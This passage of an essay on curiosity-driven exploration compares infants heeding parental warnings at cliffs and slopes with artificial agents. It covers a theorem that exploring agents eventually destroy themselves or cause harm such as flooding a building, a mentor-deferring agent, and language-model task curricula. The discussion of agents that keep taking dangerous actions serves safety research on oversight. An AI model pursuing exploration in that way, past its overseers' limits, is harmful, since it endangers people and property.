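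How a responsive person would affect a robot's learning depends on what the robot does while it waits. Suppose each step of exploration brings one new perception, which raises the robot's arousal by 1, and at 5 the robot stops exploring and calls for a person. If nobody comes, its arousal falls by 1 per step, so it explores for five steps and then waits five steps for its arousal to return to 0. In 60 steps it gets 30 new perceptions. If a person always calms it within one step, it gets 50. The person makes the robot explore more but doesn't change which things it finds new.

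If the robot instead keeps exploring while it calls, picking it up to comfort it might interrupt something it was learning. The robot can also learn about the person. *Intrinsically Motivated Social Play in Virtual Infants* (Doyle et al., 2023) describes a simulation in which an attentive caregiver helped a curious infant agent learn to predict difficult social and physical events.

Calling for comfort also takes effort from the person who answers. A designer could let the robot call less often if its caregiver rarely responds, but the robot would then need another way to calm down. If it became good enough at calming itself, it might stop calling, like the simulated infants that waited out their distress far from the caregiver.

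## Warnings: infants at a drop-off and agents with a mentor

Comfort helps a baby recover after something goes wrong. A warning could prevent the trouble, but only if the baby notices the warning and gives it more weight than the toy or the mother on the far side of the danger.

### A face across the visual cliff

*Maternal Emotional Signaling* (Sorce et al., 1985) reports studies of how one-year-olds use their mothers' expressions. The researchers used the visual cliff, a raised surface with a visible drop beneath a sheet of safety glass, so a baby sees an edge but cannot fall. They chose a 30 cm drop because infants in pilot tests had paused at it and looked toward their mothers. Each mother stood silently on the far side and held one expression while her 12-month-old crawled toward the edge.

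Within two minutes, 74 percent of the infants crossed when their mothers looked happy, and 73 percent crossed when their mothers looked interested. Only 11 percent crossed when their mothers looked angry, and none crossed when their mothers looked fearful. When there was almost no drop, most infants did not look at their mothers. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a teaching page from the University of Washington, puts that share at nearly 75 percent and reports that the infants who looked and saw fear crossed anyway.

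The result for the fearful face is weaker than it sounds. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, point out that 11 of the 17 infants who saw fear went over the brink and then retreated. The original researchers did not count them as having crossed because none of them reached their mother. The mother's expression still made a difference, since most of the infants who saw a happy face kept going over the same glass. But on a real drop-off, the 11 infants who retreated would have fallen as soon as they put their hands past the edge.

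Karasik and colleagues also object that each infant had only one trial and that about 40 percent of the infants dropped out. Many never looked at their mothers before approaching the edge. The height was probably not ambiguous either, because the highest drop that 12-month-old crawlers can manage varies from about 6 to 23 cm, and they usually refuse to crawl over a real drop of 30 cm.

*When Infants Take Mothers' Advice* (Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues, 2008) describes later experiments with the visual cliff that also gave different results. In a 1987 study with a slightly smaller drop, 63 percent of infants stayed back even though their mothers looked pleased. In a 2004 study, infants took 215 seconds on average to cross toward a positive face, longer than the whole trial in the original experiment.

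### Slopes without glass

Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues tested 24 infants on a carpeted walkway with no glass. The middle section tilted in steps of 2 degrees, and an experimenter walked beside the infant to catch any fall. The infants were 18 months old and had been walking for almost six months on average.

Before the mothers gave any advice, the researchers found each infant's borderline slope, the steepest one that the infant walked down at least two times out of three. They made the next slope 6 degrees steeper after an infant walked down safely and 4 degrees shallower after an infant fell or refused twice in a row. This took about 31 trials per infant. The borderline slopes ranged from 12 to 40 degrees, so a slope that was easy for one infant could be impossible for another.

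The mothers then encouraged their infants to walk down in one set of trials and discouraged them in another, using whatever words, gestures and expressions they liked. The researchers asked them to ignore how steep the slope was. To check this, laboratory members watched clips showing only the mothers. They correctly identified encouragement or discouragement in 89 percent of the clips but guessed whether the slope was safe, borderline or risky no better than chance. The advice therefore contained no information about the slope, and an infant who always followed it would have refused easy slopes and stepped onto impossible ones.

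No infant did that. On borderline slopes, the infants tried to walk on 74 percent of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 27 percent when their mothers discouraged them. On safer slopes, they walked about 91 percent of the time, even when their mothers discouraged them. On riskier slopes, they tried only about 12 percent of the time, even when their mothers encouraged them. Four infants ignored their mothers on every slope.

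At all levels of steepness, the other infants took longer to decide when their mothers discouraged them, about 10 seconds on average compared with 4. They seem to have taken in the warnings even on easy and impossible slopes, but followed them only where their own judgement left them unsure.

Karasik and colleagues describe an experiment in which 18-month-olds wore slippery Teflon-soled shoes. The shoes made shallow slopes uncertain, and the infants began to follow their mothers' advice on those slopes too.

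However, these studies test only part of social referencing. The mothers began talking or gesturing at the start of each trial, whether or not the infant looked at them, so the experiments show how infants use advice but not whether they would look for it at an edge.

### New walkers

In *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific*, Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues (2008) used much the same procedure with 12-month-olds. Twenty-six still crawled and had about three and a half months of practice crawling. The other 25 had been walking for just over a month.

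The crawlers tried only slopes within their ability, even when their mothers encouraged them to try steeper ones. When their mothers discouraged them, they sometimes refused safe slopes as well. The new walkers were far less careful, and the experimenter had to catch them when they stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope, which was impossible to walk down. They did this on 75 percent of trials with encouragement and on more than half with discouragement.

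The new walkers had crawled for about three months, but this did not seem to help them judge slopes on foot. In an earlier study, Adolph placed infants at the top of a 36-degree slope several times in a row. The same infants avoided the slope when they started on their hands and knees, and walked off the edge when they started upright. Not everyone agrees that infants must relearn these judgments when they begin to walk. In a 2005 experiment by Witherington and colleagues, new walkers avoided a deep visual cliff, and those with more crawling experience were more likely to do so.

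A slope descends gradually and gives infants the option of sliding, so Karasik and colleagues also tested a sheer drop. They lowered a landing platform by up to 90 cm, in 1 cm steps. The 30 infants were 11 crawlers and 10 new walkers, all aged 12 months, and 9 walkers aged 18 months. The researchers again found each infant's limit first, which averaged 12 cm for the crawlers, about 5 cm for the new walkers and 16 cm for the older walkers.

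The mothers then encouraged and discouraged their infants at five heights: 1 cm, 6 cm below the infant's limit, the limit itself, 6 cm above it, and 90 cm. The 18-month-olds' decision to walk depended on the mother's message only at the limit. For the experienced crawlers, the message also made a difference 6 cm below the limit. Both groups rarely attempted the two most dangerous drops in their usual way, whatever their mothers said.

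The table shows how often walkers in the slope and drop-off studies tried to walk down.

| Infants | Where | Mother encouraged (%) | Mother discouraged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced walkers, 18 months | borderline slope | 74 | 27 |
| New walkers, 12 months | 50-degree slope | 75 | more than 50 |
| New walkers, 12 months | drop 6 cm above their limit | 55 | 64 |
| New walkers, 12 months | 90-cm drop | 45 | 30 |

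At drop-offs 6 cm above their limit, the new walkers stepped off about as often when warned as when encouraged, and the difference was not statistically significant. Warnings helped at 90 cm, but prevented only about a third of the attempts. The percentages are rough because they come from ten infants, who each had one or two trials per height in each condition. Still, six of the ten tried to walk off the 90-cm drop, and the results resemble those of the larger group on slopes.

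Karasik and colleagues suggest that new walkers don't see that a large drop is dangerous and don't realise that they can't tell. An infant who feels sure has little reason to follow advice. Two findings count against the alternative explanation that the new walkers had learned that somebody would catch them. Infants whom Adolph tested on slopes over many weeks became more careful, and the experienced infants in the drop-off study refused dangerous drops with the same experimenter beside them.

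The mother's message affected whether 18-month-olds went down at all, as well as whether they walked. When their mothers encouraged them at a dangerous drop, they often found another way down, such as sitting and scooting or backing down feet first, though no mother had suggested this. When their mothers discouraged them, they more often stayed where they were. The study did not measure whether a warning made the infants less interested in going down.

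The adult's hands were what kept the new walkers from falling. Suppose a baby steps off a high edge 30 percent of the time despite a warning. With the warning alone, the baby's chance of getting through ten such encounters without a fall is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. If the baby steps off 45 percent of the time, as new walkers did when encouraged, the chance is about 0.25 percent. The warning helps, but after enough encounters a fall is very likely either way. In a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, Adolph advises paying special attention to safety when infants are just learning a skill, because they cannot yet perceive the limits of their abilities.

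### An agent that has to try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study artificial agents that explore enough to eventually act optimally in any environment. They prove that, under one assumption, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1 because it repeatedly takes risks.

At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired precision. Its responses may depend on the agent's entire history, and it never restarts. Much of reinforcement learning theory instead assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent can then recover from every mistake, so nothing is truly dangerous.

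Cohen and colleagues scale the agent's future reward so that it also lies between 0 and 1. With a constant discount factor,

value = (1 − γ) × the expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1, and a reward of 0.8 at every step gives 0.8. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

best possible value from here − value of the agent's own policy → 0

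The words "from here" make this a forgiving standard. If the agent falls into a pit where every action gives no reward, it counts as optimal from then on, because no other policy could do better there. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap go to zero on average over time, so an agent can meet it and still make mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

The theorem also needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, which is that no course of action in the agent's actual environment brings the value close to 1 in the long run. The agent may still receive the maximum reward now and then, even infinitely often, but it cannot get nearly the maximum all the time.

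A red button shows why the agent must keep trying things. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 at every step and passes the button every day without pressing it. Its experience is equally consistent with the button doing nothing and with the first press bringing a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If the button does bring that reward, the agent loses 0.2 in value each time it walks past, and that gap never shrinks. An agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore press the button at some point.

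If the first press does nothing, the second might still bring the reward, and so might the next press after a thousand useless ones. The agent may consider this extremely unlikely, but the definition requires it to succeed in unlikely environments too. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from single presses to plans of any finite length. If a computer could specify a plan, and the agent keeps encountering a situation in which it could start that plan, the agent carries it out infinitely often.

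Now suppose that one of these plans destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time. The chance of surviving n separate attempts is then at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 percent, the agent's chance of survival is about 37 percent after 100 attempts and less than 1 percent after 500. Because the attempts never stop, the chance of surviving them all is zero. The agent can avoid this only if it stops encountering recognisable situations in which it could destroy itself with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became unable to destroy itself, since a person can do so with even a pen.

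"Incapacitated" also covers much milder cases. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would use the word for a chess program just because it cannot destroy itself. A robot whose owners permanently fenced off every hazard would also meet the definition, even if it could still do many useful things. So the theorem does not rule out a curious agent living safely in a sufficiently protected place. Cohen and colleagues compare this with parents, who try for years to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck.

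The theorem also gives no time limit. An agent could satisfy it by surviving for a million years and then destroying itself. But the proof applies to any event, including harm to others. If the agent keeps having opportunities to flood a building, it eventually floods the building or loses those opportunities. The result is slightly weaker for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, because the opportunities may continue as long as they become rare enough.

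One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out all the time, but he thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump.

### Knowing when to stop

BayesExp and Inq, two of several agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, explore to gain information. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which shrinks over time. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Both start with a finite amount to learn, so they explore less and less. Cohen and colleagues show that both still end up destroyed or incapacitated, so the danger does not necessarily go away when curiosity fades.

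AIXI, another idealised agent, behaves differently. It assigns some probability to every computable environment and chooses the actions that maximise its expected reward. It gathers information only when doing so is likely to gain more reward than it loses. This is called instrumental information-seeking.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that has two actions, which we can picture as buttons. Button A always gives 0.5. Button B gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 per press after that, or it never gives anything. The agent starts with a probability of one half that B will never work and one quarter that it works from the start. Its discount factor is 0.9. If it tries B once and goes back to A if nothing happens, its expected value is

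0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is more than the 0.5 it would get by always pressing A, so the agent should explore at the start. Suppose it presses B at step 100 and still gets nothing. The probability that B will never work is now 102/103, and the value of planning another try is at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

The agent now does better if it never tries B again. But if B would have started working at step 200, the agent loses half of its possible reward from then on. An asymptotically optimal agent can't keep losing reward this way, so it has to keep testing B, along with everything else.

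### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that gives up the guarantee of eventual optimality and explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The mentor could be a person or an existing program. It doesn't have to be particularly good at the task, but people must be able to trust it not to do whatever they are worried about. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot as the mentor for flying an aircraft.

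Mentee has beliefs about its environment and about how the mentor behaves. When it acts for itself, it chooses whatever those beliefs imply will bring the most reward. To decide how often to hand over control, it estimates how much it would learn about both if the mentor took over for one step, two steps and so on. Written in a slightly rearranged form,

probability of deferring = sum over all lengths m of 1/(m(m + 1)) × average of min(1, η × expected information per step)

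where η is a setting that the designers choose. The average covers Mentee's current estimate for that length and its estimates from the previous m − 1 steps. The weights are 1/2 for one step, 1/6 for two, 1/12 for three and so on, and they add up to 1. With η at 0.1, for example, an expected gain of 2 bits per step at every length gives a 20 percent probability of deferring.

Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor is guaranteed to approach zero, and in the long run Mentee is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor would in its place. The first guarantee holds because Mentee starts with only a finite amount to learn. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would eventually have to gain more information than that. The second holds because, once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's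 behavior would bring. If its own plan brought less, it would change the plan.

Both guarantees assume that Mentee's starting beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy as possibilities, and that Mentee gives little weight to the very distant future. Even then, the guarantees don't make Mentee safe overall. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but when it acts for itself it may generalise badly from what it has learned and destroy itself by mistake.

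Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified version on a 10 by 10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 75% of the time, while an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. One step in a trap cancelled the expected reward from 40 steps at a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random.

Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on only about 7 percent of steps. The mentor knew every trap in advance, which made the task much easier. The test shows that an agent can benefit from a safe but otherwise unskilled mentor, but leaves open how to find one for a world that nobody fully knows.

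A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interrupts the agent less. Someone walking beside a baby on a slope can usually recognise the danger. But a mentor might never carry out some complicated and dangerous series of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, and might also fail to recognise the danger when an agent began the series. In that case, letting the mentor act is safer than relying on the mentor to intervene.

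### Curiosity bonuses outside the theorem

The theorem applies only to agents that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The curiosity bonuses that researchers use in mazes and games do not provide that guarantee.

The agent in the noisy television example was driven by prediction error. Once it moved from the toy to the television, it never left, so it would never have pressed a red button on the other side of the room. Because it doesn't try everything, it can't be asymptotically optimal, but that doesn't make it a safe design.

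Visit-count bonuses resemble upper-confidence-bound methods, which favour actions the agent has tried less often. Cohen and colleagues note that such methods don't obviously extend to environments that may lack a finite set of recurring states. Occasional random actions don't provide the guarantee either, because an agent that takes them less and less often can miss effects that appear only at very rare moments.

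RND and disagreement bonuses fade as the agent's networks learn. After a thousand useless presses of the button, neither gives the agent much reason to press it again. The bonus from Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues lasts for the agent's lifetime, but it rewards unfamiliar states, which does not ensure that the agent tries every plan.

Information gain, the idea behind learning progress, is partly an exception. BayesExp and Inq seek it, and the theorem covers them, but their guarantee depends on beliefs about every computable environment. A learning-progress bonus computed from a neural network's errors is not based on such beliefs.

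So the theorem does not imply that an agent with one of these practical bonuses will eventually destroy itself, or that it is safe. Burda and colleagues' RND agent repeatedly jumped over a rolling skull even though nothing required it to try everything. It could start again after losing a game, whereas the agents in the theorem never get a restart.

### When to defer

An 18-month-old on a borderline slope and Mentee both rely on someone else when they are uncertain, but they may be uncertain in different ways. Mentee defers when it expects to learn something. Suppose an agent began with no idea of its chances on a slope, and has since tried it 30 times and got down safely 20 times. One more try would give it only about 0.02 bits of information, compared with 0.28 for a slope it had never tried. Mentee would therefore have little reason to defer on the familiar slope, even though it can expect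 to fall about a third of the time.

Infants followed their mothers' advice on slopes where they sometimes succeeded and sometimes fell. They may have been uncertain of their chances, or they may have known that the slope was risky and let their mothers decide. The experiments do not show which. If infants defer because they know a slope is risky, a designer who copies Mentee's rule would leave out a useful reason to ask for help. The designer could add it by having the agent defer whenever a serious failure is likely enough, however certain its estimate of the odds.

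The new walkers stepped off large drops, apparently without recognising that they could not judge them, and the same problem affects either rule. Mentee avoids it in theory because its starting beliefs include the true environment as a possibility. A practical agent has to estimate its own uncertainty, and such estimates can be least reliable in unfamiliar places, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge about their noise estimates. An agent that wrongly expected to learn nothing at an edge would not defer to its mentor there, so it would need someone who could stop it without being asked.

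Mentee defers less over time. Experienced infants also rely on their own judgement for many slopes, but the slippery shoes made them rely on their mothers again. Mentee's probability of deferring can likewise rise for a while if something unexpected makes it less certain about its environment.

Mentee's mentor also influences exploration differently from a mother who warns her baby. The mother in the drop-off study could encourage or discourage her infant, but the infant still chose whether and how to go down. Mentee explores only through the mentor's actions, so it may never learn about a place the mentor doesn't visit, unless it goes there in pursuit of a reward. In the grid, the mentor's random wandering helped Mentee find dispensers, but a mentor who always took the same route could leave the best one undiscovered.

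A robot can also let a person influence what it explores without giving up control. In 2005, Andrea Thomaz, Matt Berlin and Cynthia Breazeal described a model of social referencing for Leonardo, a furry robot at MIT. When Leonardo saw an unfamiliar toy, it looked to a person and used their facial expression and tone of voice to assess the toy, then explored or avoided it accordingly. A misleading reaction could therefore make the robot avoid a harmless toy.

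## Scaffolding: who arranges what there is to explore

Somebody had to put a toy in front of the robot Leonardo before a person's face could steer it toward the toy or away from it. Adults do this for infants all day. They carry the baby from room to room, choose what to leave on the floor and put the scissors in a drawer. The infant's body also affects what there is to explore, because a baby who cannot yet sit up sees different parts of the house from one who can walk.

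### From faces to hands

In *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015) gave parents baby hats with small cameras to record what was in front of their infants. Twenty-two infants aged 1 to 11 months wore the hats during ordinary days, mostly at home. The researchers sampled one frame every five seconds, about 72,000 in all, and coders marked those that contained a face.

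The youngest infants had a face in view for nearly 15 minutes of every recorded hour, and the oldest for about 5 minutes. Each infant's recordings showed eight different people on average, but a few accounted for most of the faces. The youngest infants also saw most faces from less than two feet away, which is about as far as a newborn can make out a person's eyes.

Jayaraman and colleagues combined these figures with published norms for how long infants are awake. By three months, an infant has been awake for about 800 hours and has had a face in front of her for about 210 of them. By 11 months, the totals are about 3,100 and 620. Faces therefore take up about 18 percent of waking hours between three and 11 months (410 of 2,300), compared with 26 percent in the first three months.

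*A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that people are in view just as often for two-year-olds as for newborns, but that older children see more of those people's hands. Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith (2016) documented this change in *From faces to hands*, using 143 hours of video from 34 children between 1 month and 2 years old. In more than 85 percent of the images with hands, the hands are holding or moving an object. An older infant therefore sees many demonstrations of what people do with objects.

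*The developing infant creates a curriculum for statistical learning* (Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2018) describes infants' experience as a series of ordered data sets that changes as their bodies develop. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* makes the related argument that because human babies start moving around so late, they learn about social signals before they can explore much on their own.

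How often young children see faces may change less steadily with age than the early recordings suggested. In *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years*, Nikolov and D'Souza (2026) recorded about an hour of play at home from each of 29 children aged 2 to 30 months. Their camera had nearly three times the vertical field of view of most earlier ones. In the middle of the picture, faces became much rarer during early infancy and then slightly more common after the first year. Near the top, they became more common and then rarer again during the second year. Some of the faces missing from earlier recordings may have been above the frame. But the study had only about one child for each month of age, so a single unusual family could distort these trends.

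A head camera records what is available to an infant, which may differ from what the infant looks at. *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* cites eye-tracking studies in which infants and toddlers spent only 2 to 12 percent of their looking on faces. The number of toys they had and their distance from their parents both influenced this share. So an adult may change what an infant attends to just by putting out more toys.

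### Thousands of steps and seventeen falls

Infants can choose more of their surroundings once they begin to walk. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph, Cole and colleagues, 2012) reports that 12- to 19-month-olds averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. New walkers covered more ground than experienced crawlers and fell about as often, which may be why good crawlers start walking.

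A first-person account of the research, published in Popular Science, describes a laboratory playroom with toys, stairs and a little slide. Infants took more steps, about 4,000 an hour, when their caregiver was there but not playing with them. Playing with an adult seems to keep infants in one place, even though an adult's presence can help them explore further away.

Toys affect where infants go more than how much they move. In later experiments, infants walked roughly as much in an empty room as in a room full of toys. But with toys, they went farther from their caregivers and into new areas, while in the empty room they kept returning to the same areas.

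Many machines would soon break if they fell seventeen times an hour. With a 1 percent chance of damage per fall, a robot's chance of getting through ten hours undamaged would be 0.99¹⁷⁰, or about 18 percent. Cole and Adolph suggest that infancy may be designed to make such errors trivial. An infant falls a short distance, usually onto a floor that an adult has cleared. This protection mainly reduces the harm from practising and leaves the infant free to continue.

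### Training networks on what babies see

Researchers can test whether the order of infant experience matters by changing the order in which a neural network sees it, which they can't do with infants. Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, used head-camera video from infants aged 2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months, about 40 hours from each group. The main network learned by filling in hidden parts of short clips. It had no curiosity bonus and could not choose what to watch, so the experiment tested the effect of order alone.

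One network trained on the three age groups from youngest to oldest, another from oldest to youngest, and a third on a random mixture throughout. The researchers then tested how useful each network's internal descriptions were for recognising actions and movements in other videos. The network trained in developmental order did best, and the one trained in reverse did worst.

After a single stage of training, before order could matter, networks trained on the youngest infants' video already did better than those trained on video from the oldest infants or from adults. Sheybani and colleagues attribute this to what young infants see, which changes slowly and has few edges. When they trained the networks on still frames, or on frames with a similar number of edges at every age, the advantage of training in developmental order shrank considerably.

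The benefit of a good order also shrank when the networks trained for longer, so a good order may mostly help a network learn sooner. Two other kinds of network showed the same pattern, although more weakly.

Later work turns this into a training method. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, networks trained on an infant-like series of images before standard training recognised objects and judged depth better than networks given standard training alone.

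The video collections have also grown. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes BabyView, the largest so far, with more than 800 hours from 31 children. But the children were 6 to 30 months old, so BabyView lacks video from the early months that helped most in the experiment by Sheybani and colleagues. *EgoBabyVLM* also mentions a network that learned to match words to objects from 61 hours of one child's video, but notes that it is still unclear how robust and general such learning is.

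### A virtual playroom

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) placed a virtual infant in a closed room where it could choose to explore a pink ball, a green ball or a caregiver. The infant could turn, move around and swing two jointed arms at the height of the balls. Its only reward was a curiosity bonus.

The caregiver followed a script. At the start of each 200-second episode, it watched the infant and waited for it to point, which meant facing something with an arm straight out for half a second. What happened next depended on what the infant pointed at:

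- If it pointed at the caregiver, the caregiver moved behind it and waited for it to look, then moved behind it again.
- If it pointed at the pink ball, the caregiver fetched the ball, waited for the infant to look and rolled the ball to it.
- If it pointed at the green ball, the caregiver kept throwing that ball around the room.

If the infant never pointed, the caregiver only watched it for the whole episode. Doyle and colleagues trained three infants with each bonus for 20 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. They used two versions of learning progress. One compared the agent's current model with its model from a fixed number of steps earlier, and the other with a slowly updated average of its past models.

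The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the infant started each kind of play.

| What drove the infant | Hide and seek | Rolling the pink ball | Throwing the green ball | Any play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Learning progress, fixed earlier model | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Random actions | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
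| Learning progress, averaged model | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

With three of the bonuses, the infant started play far more often than it did when acting at random, although none of them rewarded social contact. Pointing at the caregiver was rewarding because it made things happen, not because it brought comfort.

The 14 percent is surprising, because learning progress is arguably the bonus most like a child's interest. Kim and colleagues had also used this version, and their agent preferred to watch animate objects. In the playroom, an agent using it started play less often than the random agent but moved around more. On a scale where 100 means spending equal time in every part of the room, it scored 38 and the random agent 5. The other learning-progress agent hardly started play more often than chance, but it learned to predict other agents' experiences well. Starting play is therefore a poor measure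 of how much an agent explores or learns.

The simulated infant rewarded for prediction error mostly asked for the pink ball, then spent most of its time with it batting it back and forth between its arms. Its predictions stayed poor even after a lot of practice, so the reward stayed high. Doyle and colleagues treat this as a case of the noisy television problem, though here the agent created the unpredictable motion itself, using its arms and a ball that followed the simulator's physics.

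The caregiver did nothing to discourage this. It took the ball back after a fixed time, but only to roll it again. It supplied novelty whenever the infant pointed, never warned the infant or got tired of the game, and had no rule for deciding when the infant had had enough. A parent who saw a baby do the same thing for hours would probably put the ball away or offer something else. In the simulation, putting the ball away would have changed what the agent pursued without changing its bonus, at least until the agent found something else it could not predict.

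### A caregiver who seldom responds

In their second experiment, Doyle and colleagues gave every infant the disagreement bonus and varied the caregiver. At the start of each episode, they randomly set whether the caregiver would respond to pointing. The chance of a responsive caregiver stayed the same throughout a training run and ranged from 1 to 99 percent across runs.

The researchers then tested what each infant's model had learned, using sequences recorded from infants whose caregivers had responded in at least 95 percent of episodes and from infants whose caregivers had responded in at most 5 percent. The balls and the caregiver were the hard things to predict when the caregiver was responsive. The infant's own body was harder to predict with an unresponsive caregiver than with a responsive one. Doyle and colleagues conclude that infants with little to interact with had turned to exploring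 their own movements.

Training with a responsive caregiver made the infants' models much better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in sequences with a responsive caregiver, and slightly worse in sequences with an unresponsive one. For predictions of the infant's own body, the gain and the loss were about equal.

Some of this is just practice, since an infant whose caregiver throws balls sees more flying balls. But although every infant had the same bonus, what each one explored depended on whether its caregiver responded. The experiment used only the disagreement bonus, so it doesn't show whether a less responsive caregiver would have kept the prediction-error agent from batting its ball.

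### A language model that chooses the tasks

A designer can script the caregiver in a room with two balls. With thousands of possible tasks, the designer would have to know which ones suited the agent at every stage of training. Measuring learning progress can help by picking out tasks the agent is getting better at, but many learnable tasks are hardly worth learning. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. They used a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting.

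They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent collects materials and makes tools. They chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones that repeated an interesting task, such as collecting wood two to ten times. They also included 1,023 tasks that they treated as impossible for the agent.

Learning progress here meant the recent change in how often the agent succeeded at a task. It determined how often each task came up in training. The agent's reward came from completing the task, so learning progress was a way of choosing what to practise, not a curiosity bonus. The language model, GPT-3, received a description of the game, some example labels and a list of tasks the agent already did well, then labelled the other tasks as interesting or boring. The program multiplied the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001.

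Suppose the agent is improving equally fast at all 105 possible tasks, 15 of which are interesting. If it chooses tasks by learning progress alone, it spends 14 percent of its practice on the interesting ones. If the language model also sorts the tasks correctly, the interesting tasks have a combined weight of 15 and the boring ones 0.09, so the agent spends more than 99 percent of its practice on interesting tasks.

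Zhang and colleagues also used BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions such as fetching a ball and opening a door. They used GPT-4 in this environment. The table gives the number of tasks the agent completed at least 20 percent of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
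| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 | 8 |

In Crafter, the language model helped the agent learn more of the boring tasks too, even though they rarely came up. An agent that is good at collecting wood can usually do it several times. In BabyAI, eight of 1,364 tasks is still very few, but many of the tasks were extremely hard.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the language model with an oracle that always sorted tasks into interesting and boring ones correctly by the researchers' own standard. The agents learned almost equally well with either. However, the researchers had decided in advance that repetition was boring, and they had given the model examples of the judgements they wanted. The result shows that the model could apply their idea of what is interesting, but not that it would find the best tasks if nobody had sorted them first. The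 model also did well when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones, or the same tasks under other names.

A fixed reduction like this would not be enough in a much larger world. With a million boring tasks instead of 90, their combined weight would be 1,000, compared with 15 for the interesting ones, and the agent would spend 98.5 percent of its practice on boring tasks. When the set of tasks is unlimited, the language model has to suggest tasks instead of sorting them.

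Zhang and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, but could not yet pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. It also wrote code to check whether the agent had done each one. The agent learned more tasks this way than with random tasks, whether or not the researchers then used learning progress to choose among them. But the random tasks could require up to ten conditions in a row, and most were too hard. GPT-4's tasks may have worked better partly because they were easier.

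A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has the language model write the environments as well as the tasks. The model reads a few related tasks from an archive and proposes a new one. It then judges whether the proposal is interestingly different from the most similar tasks in the archive. *OMNI-EPIC* compares this to a researcher who gets an idea from a few papers and then checks the literature. The check is useful because the whole archive is too long for the model to read at once, and because judging an idea is often easier than having a good one.

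The language model does much of what an adult does in choosing toys, and it can keep adding new ones as the agent improves, but it doesn't do the rest of an adult's job. In Crafter, the agent also needed little protection or rest, because the researchers had removed the need to fight enemies, find food or sleep.

### When the next toy is one step away

Whoever controls an agent's surroundings limits what its curiosity can lead to, but the curiosity bonus still affects what the agent does within those limits. A designer who knows only the bonus or only the surroundings therefore cannot predict much about what the agent will explore. In the same playroom, one infant batted a ball between its arms while others, with different bonuses, divided their time among three games. When infants had the same bonus but different caregivers, some explored the balls and others explored their own bodies.

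An agent on an open network can change its own surroundings by following a link, downloading a program or writing to a stranger, and each of these can give it more to explore. We can see how this affects a curious agent by returning to the toy whose prediction error starts at 1 and falls by 10 percent with each visit.

Suppose there is an endless supply of such toys, all equally easy to learn about, and that travelling to the next one takes t steps without any reward. If the agent visits each toy n times before it leaves, its error there falls by 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so

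average learning progress per step = (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (n + t)

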